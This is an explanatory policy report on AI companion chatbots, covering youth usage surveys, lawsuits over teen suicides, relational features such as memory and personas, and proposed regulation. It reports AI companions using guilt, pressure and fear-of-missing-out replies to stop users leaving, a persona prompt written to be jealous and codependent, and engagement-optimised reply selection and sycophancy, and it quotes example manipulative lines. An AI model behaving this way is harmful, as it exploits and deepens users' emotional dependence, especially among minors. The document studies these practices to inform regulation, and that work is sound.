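# Relational and Persuasive Design in AI Companions: How It Works and How It Might Be Regulated

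## What AI companions are and why lawmakers turned to their design

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or marketed for an ongoing social or emotional relationship with the user. Character.AI, Replika and Nomi are among the best known. Their users choose or build a character and talk to it as a friend, partner or confidant, sometimes for months. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are tools for many tasks, including finding information, drafting text and helping with homework. Both kinds of product run on large language models, programs that write a reply by repeatedly predicting a plausible next word, using patterns in vast amounts of text.

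Since 2024, families have sued the makers of both, and legislators have begun to write rules for them. American states have moved fastest. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts about 100 state chatbot bills introduced in 2026 and 16 signed into law by the end of July. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) told the European Parliament in May that the EU had no law specific to AI companions, though its general rules on AI, online platforms and data protection might apply.

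A general-purpose chatbot can become a companion without any change to the product. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy, started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His father, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the chatbot began replying like a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that Mathias later disclosed suicidal thoughts in the same chats. Mathias died in April 2026, aged 15. No court has tested his father's account of the chatbot's role.

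His use of ChatGPT for more than homework was not unusual. JCOTS cites a 2025 survey of British 13- to 17-year-olds in which 79% had used an AI companion, and the "companion" they favoured was ChatGPT. The commission's staff conclude that, for policy purposes, there is no meaningful distinction between AI companions and chatbots that people happen to use for company. That may go too far, because the two were not equally safe in a test the same report describes. Researchers posed as adolescents in crisis to 25 chatbots, and the general-purpose ones responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for the companions.

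### Relational features, retention features and dependence

A relational feature is a design choice that makes a chatbot seem to have a relationship with its user, such as having it profess feelings or recall past confidences. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen’s Friend* describes companions that explain a slow reply by saying they were away, or apologise for nagging by saying they missed the user. A retention feature is a design choice that lengthens a conversation or brings the user back, such as a question at the end of every reply, a push notification or a reward for logging in each day. A message such as "I'll miss you", sent as the user tries to leave, is both relational and a retention feature, because it professes a feeling and makes leaving harder.

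Attachment to a chatbot is a bond in which the user is fond of it, turns to it for comfort and would be sorry to lose it. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other support. Either can occur without the other. A teenager may be fond of a Character.AI character, talk to it at weekends and stop without trouble during exams. Another may feel no affection for ChatGPT but be unable to settle a worry without consulting it.

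Official documents tend not to separate attachment from dependence. JCOTS, for example, describes emotional dependency as "deep, sometimes obsessive attachments" that end in grief or distress when an update changes the chatbot's persona. The difference matters in drafting a law because a rule against attachment would cover most of what people want from an AI companion. Lawmakers could avoid this by targeting only dependence, but then someone would have to judge when a user's reliance has become hard to give up, and would need a way to do so. One of the Virginia bills that the commission reviewed would have made this the responsibility of the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users.

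### Older attachments to machines and media

People confided in computer programs long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that searched a user's sentence for keywords and reworked the sentence into a reply, usually a question. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. A user who typed that she was unhappy might be asked whether coming here would help her not to be unhappy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after she exchanged a few lines with it.

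The usual term for this kind of one-sided bond, "para-social," dates from 1956, when the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined it for the intimacy that audiences feel with radio and television performers who do not know they exist. Viewers feel addressed even though the performer speaks to everyone at once and cannot answer them.

The label "parasocial" doesn't quite fit a relationship with a chatbot, because the chatbot replies to the user individually, even though no person at the other end knows the user or owes them anything. Like today's companions, the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet of the 1990s, worked on its owner's sense of obligation, but an article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that its limited script kept the stakes low for most people. Today's companions can bring up a personal detail from months earlier, adjust their tone to the user's mood and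 carry on an unscripted conversation for as long as the user likes.

### How many young people use them

Surveys give similar estimates of how many young Americans use chatbots at all. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *How Teens Use and View AI*, found that 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds use them. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that rates media for families, found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds do.

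Surveys differ widely on how many teenagers use chatbots for company. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports the highest figure. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) summarises a survey that YouGov ran in France for the think tank interface, where Galissaire is a researcher.

| Survey | Sample | Dates | Social or emotional use |
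|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, on companions | 1,060 US teenagers, 13–17 | April–May 2025 | 72% had ever used an AI companion; over half did so at least a few times a month |
| Pew (McClain and colleagues) | 1,458 US teenagers, 13–17 | 25 September–9 October 2025 | 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
| Common Sense Media, on AI use | 1,204 US children, 9–17 | 18–26 March 2026 | 37% of those who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it |
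| interface/YouGov (Galissaire) | 970 French children, 11–17 | 24–30 June 2026 | 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions; 14% of AI users that age confided in AI |

Most of the gap between 72% and 12% probably comes from differences in the questions. The 2025 Common Sense survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and counted teenagers who had tried one only once. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that the definition included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey, was surprised by the result and told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with language models in general, although the question explained the difference. Pew asked about particular uses instead, and its 12% is close to a figure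 JCOTS cites from RAND and Harvard researchers, who found that 13% of American youth had used generative AI for mental health advice.

The 37% can't be compared directly with Pew's number because it covers only children who use AI. As a share of all those surveyed, it is roughly a third. It also counts any discussion of a personal problem, which is a broader category than seeking support. Together, the figures suggest that only a minority of teenagers make regular emotional use of AI, that occasional personal use is considerably more common, and that the 72% is a poor guide to how many have anything like a relationship with a chatbot.

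Children start using AI chatbots and companions young. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a separate survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, published in October 2026. More than a third of the 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Parents do not always know how much their children use AI. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but the figure based on their parents' answers was 26%.

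None of these surveys measured emotional dependence directly. Common Sense Media found that 20% of young AI users, and 42% of daily users, would find it hard to go a month without AI, but the question covered homework help as well as company. Among French teenagers who use AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose tools. Galissaire cautions that this shows how teenagers feel about their time and is not evidence of addiction. In the American data, only 11% of teenage users told the Youth AI Safety Institute's researchers that they enjoyed AI "a lot", which is some evidence against the idea that teenagers are captivated by it.

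Adults also use chatbots for emotional support. In February 2026, one in five American adults under 30 said they did, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

### The Garcia and Raine cases

Two deaths did more than any survey to draw legislators' attention to AI companions. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court. According to Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026) reports her allegation that he killed himself shortly after the chatbot encouraged him to.

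These remained allegations. In May 2025 the judge let most of the suit go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but she did not rule on whether the chatbot had caused the death. A court filing on 7 January 2026 disclosed that the companies had agreed to settle. They also settled with other families in New York, Colorado and Texas at around the same time. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the parties did not disclose the terms. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and allowed 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Because the case settled, it gives later courts no finding on whether the chatbot caused the death.

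*Raine v. OpenAI* raised the same issue about a general-purpose chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to a summary of the complaint in Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged Adam's messages about self-harm, but ChatGPT never ended the conversations. The Raines allege that it drew him into further conversation and a psychologically dependent relationship, and eventually gave him instructions that assisted his suicide.

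OpenAI denies liability. In a public statement on the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but this admission did not extend to what happened to Adam Raine.

His parents' claims remain undecided. They sued in San Francisco Superior Court, where Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI as of 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal. Much in those suits depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family does not have to prove that a company was careless, only that a defect in the product caused the harm. OpenAI argues that it provides a service, to which that standard would not apply. The families respond that ChatGPT's design is defective because it put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

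### From what a chatbot says to how it relates

The first state laws dealt mostly with dangerous output. New York's, passed in 2025, requires operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, also passed in 2025, requires a protocol to keep chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and bars sexually explicit material for users the operator knows are minors. Rules like these apply to particular messages, and an operator can partly meet them with a filter.

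The complaints by Garcia and the Raines both include messages that any content rule would forbid. But they also allege a dependence that built up over many conversations, which such a filter would largely miss. Most messages in those conversations may be harmless on their own, such as a warm greeting, a remembered detail, or one more question before bed. State attorneys general have made similar claims. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general accused Character.AI of hooking minors through deceptive and addictive design. Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of their claims resemble those the states had just settled with Meta over social media.

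Proposed rules have followed. JCOTS advises Virginia's legislators to "target design features rather than content", and to cover every chatbot, however it is marketed. The European Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would regulate the relationship between chatbot and user more directly. As Galissaire describes its Article 14, a provider could not design a chatbot to imitate a human relationship if this would probably make the user emotionally dependent, and by default could not use what a child said in one conversation in the next. A chatbot could breach either rule without saying anything about suicide or sex.

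There is less evidence for rules of this kind than for blocking instructions for self-harm. JCOTS concedes that little research yet shows that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It recommends legislating anyway, because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies hold most of the data that could settle the question.

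## Design features that make a chatbot feel like a relationship

The developer that trains a language model sets how it talks by default. The operator, which may be a different company, then writes instructions for a particular character, decides what to store about each user and builds the app. A rule against chatbots claiming to have feelings would therefore apply partly to the developer, while a rule about memory or notifications would apply almost entirely to the operator.

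### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

A model that has only learned to predict text can imitate almost any tone. Developers then give it a default tone, such as a warm one, through post-training, in which they train it on sample replies and on people's judgements of which reply is better. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes instructions for making ordinary replies warmer without changing the facts. They include validating the user's feelings, saying "we", and writing as if to a trusted friend.

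Chatbots may also become warmer without anyone intending it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for "relationship-seeking", which covers simulated emotion, humour, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Kirk and colleagues suspect post-training is responsible, because people usually judge replies after a single exchange, when warmth is most appealing. In their own trial, British adults at first found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than deliberately distant ones, but the gap had fallen to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. This is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it, because they did not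 examine how companies had trained the 100 models.

The operator's main tool is the system prompt, written instructions that the model receives along with the conversation and that users normally can't see. In 2025 404 Media reported that the website of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was exposing the prompts behind its personas, an incident that OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) dates to August. One persona was Ani, an animated girlfriend. A reposted text, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes the model as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" and as extremely jealous, and instructs it to reveal its life story gradually. The repost is not an official document, but MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* also reports that xAI's instructions called Ani "codependent". Grok also had doctor and therapist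 personas, which suggests how far an operator can change a chatbot's manner by changing its instructions.

Memory adds facts about the user to the text the model works from. The interface supplies everything outside that text, such as the character's name, picture and voice, and the notifications on the user's phone.

### The relational features one by one

Most relational features depend on more than one of these layers, but usually one layer does most of the work.

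| Feature | Example | Layer that mainly produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Named character | "Leo", 17, who plays the guitar | System prompt; the interface shows the name and picture |
| Professed feelings | "I missed you" | Training, which a system prompt can strengthen |
| Emotional mirroring | A subdued reply to a sad message | Training |
| Self-disclosure | "I was shy at school too" | System prompt, through the character's backstory |
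| Unprompted questions about feelings | "How are you really doing?" during homework | System prompt |
| Persistent memory | "Did you make up with your sister?" | Memory store |
| Voice and avatar | A softer tone, a worried face | Interface, with separate speech and animation software |
| Constant availability | An answer within seconds at 3 a.m. | Interface and servers |
| Messages the chatbot sends first | "Thinking of you. How did the test go?" | Interface; the model may write the words |

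In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) argue that a relationship with a chatbot feels mutual when the chatbot responds to what the user has just said, builds on their shared history, and seems to be someone in particular. They analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbot relationships that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. Posters felt guilt or grief over a companion even when they knew it was artificial. The posts can't show how common this is, because people who write about a chatbot relationship on Reddit are not typical users, and nobody verified their ages.

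A name and backstory do much to make a chatbot seem like a particular person. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, describes research chatbots with detailed personas, including a 12-year-old called Noel who has low vision. Some researchers gave their characters worries of their own so that adolescents would confide in return. According to earlier work cited in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026), even a single disclosure by a chatbot draws deeper disclosures from users. Because a chatbot has no past, the operator has to write one or the model has to generate one.

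When a chatbot professes feelings, it can also imply that its character has a life between conversations. In a test by Sciences Po and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, a tester asked Replika to be their girlfriend. It replied that it had "thought about asking you the same thing".

Emotional mirroring is harder to define because it can mean recognising a feeling or sharing it. Psychologists call the first cognitive empathy and the second affective empathy, and *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) applies this distinction to chatbots. A chatbot only needs to recognise the user's feeling to say "That sounds frustrating", but when it says "It breaks my heart to hear that", it claims to share the feeling.

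Voice conveys emotion that text leaves out. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) writes that users called ChatGPT's tone "flirtatious" on the day OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. Avatars add a face and gestures, and xAI's avatars react to the conversation with movements and expressions.

A chatbot is more available than any friend can be, and operators advertise this. Replika's website describes its companion as "Always here to listen and talk." *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while working or talked to it every night before bed.

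When a chatbot messages a user first, the message looks spontaneous. A language model produces text only when a program calls it, so the operator's software has to trigger the message, for example after two days of silence or on the date of an exam. The operator could switch this feature off without retraining the model.

### How persistent memory works

The model itself keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends. When it later appears to remember something, it is using text that the operator's software saved and supplied again.

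The first step in chatbot memory is saving information about the user. OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the model wrote during a chat, usually after a clear cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that draws on past chats without the user asking. A newer version, released in June 2026, keeps revising what it has stored, so that after the trip "You're going to Singapore" becomes "You went to Singapore". ChatGPT's memory is now a profile that software compiles from everyday conversation.

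Next, the software has to select which stored information to give the model. The simplest method is to supply everything. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial by Google DeepMind researchers, put a running summary of each participant's earlier conversations into the system prompt every day. Other systems search for relevant material. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) studied a voice agent that stored a summary after each session and, at every turn, retrieved the fragments of past conversations most relevant to the current one. ChatGPT looks for stored context only when it is likely to improve the reply, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

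The software then adds the selected text to the model's input, alongside the system prompt and the user's new message, and the model predicts a reply from all of it. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a user who once said she liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. A memory of an argument with a friend would work the same way. From the second session on, Sumida and colleagues' agent also used memory to open the conversation, with a line about something the user had said last time.

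Using a memory and mentioning it are separate decisions. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users about what their companions remembered and forgot. One was pleased when her companion asked whether the jasmine she had prepared last time had dried. But it also asked if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been low two days before. Another user had told his companion that he was afraid of thunder, or had given it reason to store this, and the companion interrupted a life-or-death scene in their role-play to comfort him.

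In each case, the stored facts were accurate, but the chatbot used them at the wrong time. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that make a model choose whether to ignore a memory, use it without mentioning it, mention it, or ask the user first. Two AI judges preferred the resulting replies by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, but no users have rated them.

Memory controls also act on different steps. If a ChatGPT user selects "Don't mention this again", OpenAI reduces future references to the information but keeps the chat it came from. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Parents can switch off memory on a linked teenager's account, but ChatGPT can still use past context for some safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations. A legal limit on memory would likewise have to specify whether it restricts saving, using or mentioning information.

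### The experiment by Kim and colleagues

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) compared a chatbot that used relational language with one that avoided it. The researchers recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, through an online research platform. Everyone read two conversations, in random order, in which a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5 and matched them for length, at 175 and 179 words.

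The relational chatbot tells the student that it cares and is proud of them, and says, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The transparent one says that AI doesn't experience feelings and describes what many students feel. Both give similar advice about talking to the group.

Of the 253 adolescents included in the comparison, 66.8% chose the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. These percentages exclude 27 adolescents who wanted to talk to neither chatbot and four who were unsure. Including them lowers the share who chose the relational chatbot to about 60%. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, but 53.4% chose the relational chatbot and 28.8% the transparent one.

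On five-point scales, adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human-like than the transparent one (4.03 against 3.30), more likable (4.38 against 3.77), more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64) and emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83). Kim and colleagues conclude that the two seemed similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. That result only weakly supports their conclusion. The relational chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88, a wider gap than the one for trust, which was significant in a model with different adjustments. Some adolescents may well have found the transparent chatbot less useful.

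Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have more difficulties. Their parents rated their family relationships at 46.6 on average, on a scale where 50 is typical, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent chatbot. Their self-reported anxiety averaged 51.3, compared with 44.9, and they reported more stress. The groups did not differ significantly in depression. The gaps were moderate, both groups were mostly near the norm, and only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot. A single survey also cannot show whether unhappy adolescents are drawn to relational chatbots or whether using them had affected the adolescents.

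The larger limitation is that participants judged someone else's conversation after a minute or two of reading, rather than talking to a chatbot themselves. The transcripts also differ in ways besides the relational features. The transparent chatbot stiffly refers to itself as "AI", and the fictional student's lines are not the same in both. Adolescents may have been responding to how natural the writing was as well as how warm it was. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences may have contributed, and call for studies that vary one element at a time, such as first-person pronouns, memory or promises of support.

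### Studies that separate the features

No one appears to have directly replicated the study with adolescents, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues offers a partial check using live conversations. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model more or less relationship-seeking by adjusting its internal calculations rather than rewriting its prompt. On 100-point scales, people found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likable, but no more helpful. This supports Kim and colleagues' interpretation of their result, at least for adults. People found a moderately relationship-seeking version most appealing, and the most intense one put them off.

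The trial separately varied whether the chatbot could access earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed this memory, but it shifted their view of the AI only 3 points along a scale from tool to friend, compared with 14 points for a relationship-seeking style. The style even created an illusion of memory, since among participants whose chatbot had none, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised.

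Akbulut and colleagues also found that memory had little effect on closeness. Their 992 participants discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for five days, and felt closer to it each day whether or not it had access to earlier sessions. The amount of personal information participants shared rose faster in the memory group, although that group didn't report disclosing more. This effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. The researchers had told the model not to escalate emotion after it did so in a pilot, so the results may not apply to a companion with instructions like Ani's.

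Smaller studies are somewhat more favourable to memory. In *Not Forgotten* (2026), people rated a humanoid robot head as warmer and more trustworthy when it could refer to past exchanges, but the majority who preferred that version (27 of 43) was not statistically significant. Sumida and colleagues followed 24 students through ten sessions and found that those who felt better remembered in one session were more comfortable disclosing things in the next. However, all 24 used the same memory system. Earlier enjoyment and familiarity also predicted how well they felt remembered, so liking the agent may have made its memory seem better.

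The best evidence on self-disclosure comes from *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). German students answered personal questions and read a partner's answers, which either a person or an AI had written in advance. When students believed the partner was human, they felt closer to it if an AI had written the answers, apparently because those answers disclosed more. Telling students that the partner was an AI reduced the closeness but did not eliminate it. The researchers measured disclosure by counting words about the self, emotions and social life. They did not vary it directly, so something else in the AI's answers could explain part of the effect.

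There is less research on voice and avatars. In a study of 36 young adults, *TANDE* (2026) varied the nods and murmurs an avatar used to show it was listening, and found no overall difference. A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which of the three people used influenced their emotional dependence and problematic use.

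Current evidence suggests that a chatbot's conversational style does more than its memory to make adults see it as a friend. We don't know whether this holds for a 13-year-old who has used the same companion for a year.

### One message, two replies

Suppose a 14-year-old types "I had a bad day" into a companion app at eleven at night. The operator has named the character Leo and given him a backstory, and the memory store contains a note that she argued with her friend Priya on Monday. Leo's reply might consist of these phrases:

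| Phrase | Relational feature | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no, I hate that." | Professed feeling | Training, perhaps strengthened by the system prompt |
| "You must feel awful." | Emotional mirroring | Training |
| "Is it Priya again?" | Persistent memory | The stored note, placed in the model's input |
| "I had days like that at school too." | Self-disclosure by a named character | Backstory in the system prompt |
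| "What are you feeling right now?" | Unprompted question about feelings | System prompt |
| "I'm here all night." | Constant availability | An app that never closes; training or the prompt supplies the words |

The interface could add a worried face and a softer voice. The next afternoon, it could send a notification asking how things went with Priya, combining memory with an unprompted message.

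A chatbot without these features could still give a kind answer:

| Phrase | What it does |
|---|---|
| "That sounds like a hard day." | Acknowledges her message without claiming a feeling |
| "Did one thing go wrong, or several?" | Asks about events, so that any advice fits |
| "I can suggest ways to handle it tomorrow." | Offers practical help |
| "It might also help to tell someone at home." | Directs her to other people |

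Kim and colleagues' transparent chatbot would also have mentioned that AI has no feelings. Child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) wanted chatbots to use affirming language with vulnerable young people, as the second reply does. One expert was unsure about also making the style more informal, calling it a "double-edged sword" because a child might then see the AI as more human.

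A rule against chatbots claiming to have feelings could prohibit "I hate that" and still allow "That sounds like a hard day." The question about Priya is harder to regulate because it saves the girl from explaining the argument again, but it may also be the phrase that most makes her feel Leo knows her.

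## Design features that prolong conversations and bring users back

An operator can keep people talking by deliberately adding features such as notifications or daily rewards. It can also measure how long people talk and use an automated process to find the replies that prolong conversations. This process can produce pleas not to leave without anyone at the company writing or even thinking of them.

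### Engagement as a training target

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) is the clearest public account of the automated method, though it is already old. It describes how Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, selected its chatbots' replies. Chai started with GPT-J, a small language model that anyone could download, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversational data had made the model bland.

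The researchers then trained a second model to predict whether a given reply would keep the user talking. This kind of model, called a reward model, scores replies so that another process can favour the high-scoring ones. The training data came from Chai's own users. The researchers labelled a reply engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages after it, and not engaging otherwise, without anyone judging whether the reply was kind, true or good for the user.

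When a user sends a message, the language model writes several candidate replies and the app sends the one with the highest score:

R(r) = probability that the user keeps talking, given reply r and the conversation so far

reply sent = argmax R(r), for r in {r₁, r₂, …, rₙ}

"Argmax" selects the candidate reply with the highest score. Chai normally used four candidates, but the example below uses three. The user has just written that she should probably start her homework. The replies and scores are invented.

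| Candidate reply | R(r) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Good luck with it!" | 0.35 | Discarded |
| "Which subject is it?" | 0.61 | Discarded |
| "Wait, you were in my dream last night." | 0.78 | Sent |

The system selects the third reply because earlier users tended to answer messages like it. It would also select a good joke or a useful suggestion with the same score, since selection depends only on the score.

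Chai tested its chatbot on live users with and without a reward model. Irvine and colleagues report that reward models made conversations up to 70% longer, and that one trained on 12 million examples made them 51% longer. They also compared reward models with different targets in a 30-day trial on new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
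| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains, so if 10 users in 100 had previously come back after a month, the best version would have brought back about 13.

As the first two rows show, selecting replies for longer conversations lengthened them most but did least to bring users back, whereas selecting replies that users didn't reject hardly lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in returning users. The second target is closer to satisfaction, so an operator that wants users to return has some reason to please them as well as keep them talking. Neither target measures whether users are better off. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves. Their paper is also a company's account of its own product, and it is unfinished, with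 "X%" still standing in for some results.

Much larger companies now do similar work. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a model optimised for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. With version 12, the developers' reward model scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, yet real users engaged less. Training had fitted the model to quirks of the reward model instead of the users' tastes it was supposed to represent. The developers then aimed to keep that figure below 65%.

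### What companions reply when users say goodbye

A conversation's length alone doesn't show manipulation, because people may stay for good reasons. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) avoids this problem by examining the moment after a user says they want to leave.

The researchers first audited six apps, using a language model to write the user's side of 200 short conversations on each. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, with a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Replies on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, used none. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

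The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie, chose a goodbye message, and was randomly given either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one in reply. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to 10 minutes.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average further messages in the experiment | Average further seconds |
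|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
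| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on regardless | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral farewell | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 16 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.)

Every tactic that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people in the conversation longer. They put the largest increase at 14-fold, although their average message counts, 3.60 against 0.23 after a neutral farewell, imply nearly 16-fold. Either ratio makes the effect sound larger than it was, because people who got a neutral farewell almost never wrote again. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds and a few very short messages. It also invites at least one reply, because the user has to answer to hear the "one more thing".

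To learn why people stayed, the researchers asked participants to rate how curious, angry and guilty they had felt, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages under all five tactics but not for extra time, which is consistent with people sending short protests like "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered a manipulative farewell. In three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it.

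A further experiment with 1,160 adults found that the curiosity message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment unchanged, which is fairly good evidence that people were not staying for pleasure. The evidence that curiosity and anger caused people to stay is weaker than the evidence that the messages prolonged conversations, because the researchers randomised only the messages and asked people about their feelings afterwards.

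Clingy farewells can drive users away from an app. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one farewell and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral farewell scored 46 out of 100, restraint 74 and emotional neglect 70. Fear of missing out, the tactic that held people longest, scored 43, so it did not measurably increase their stated likelihood of leaving. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. His own data only partly support this, since participants rated the fear-of-missing-out message, which appeals to curiosity, as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, even though it didn't make them more likely to say they would leave. In a later summary, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity prolongs use less when people perceive an intent to manipulate them.

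The audit can't establish why the companions produced these farewells. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may object to a goodbye regardless of how the operator trained the model. Chai had the lowest rate of the five companions, even though it is the only company here known to have selected replies for engagement. It may have changed its methods since 2023.

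All the participants were adults talking to a chatbot they had just met. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to have little effect so early, but acknowledge that it could matter more in a longer or more intimate relationship. A 14-year-old who has confided in the same character for a year might find "I exist solely for you" much harder to dismiss. No experiment has tested this, and one would be difficult to run ethically.

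### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. It can appear without anyone asking for it, as can clingy replies to a user's goodbye.

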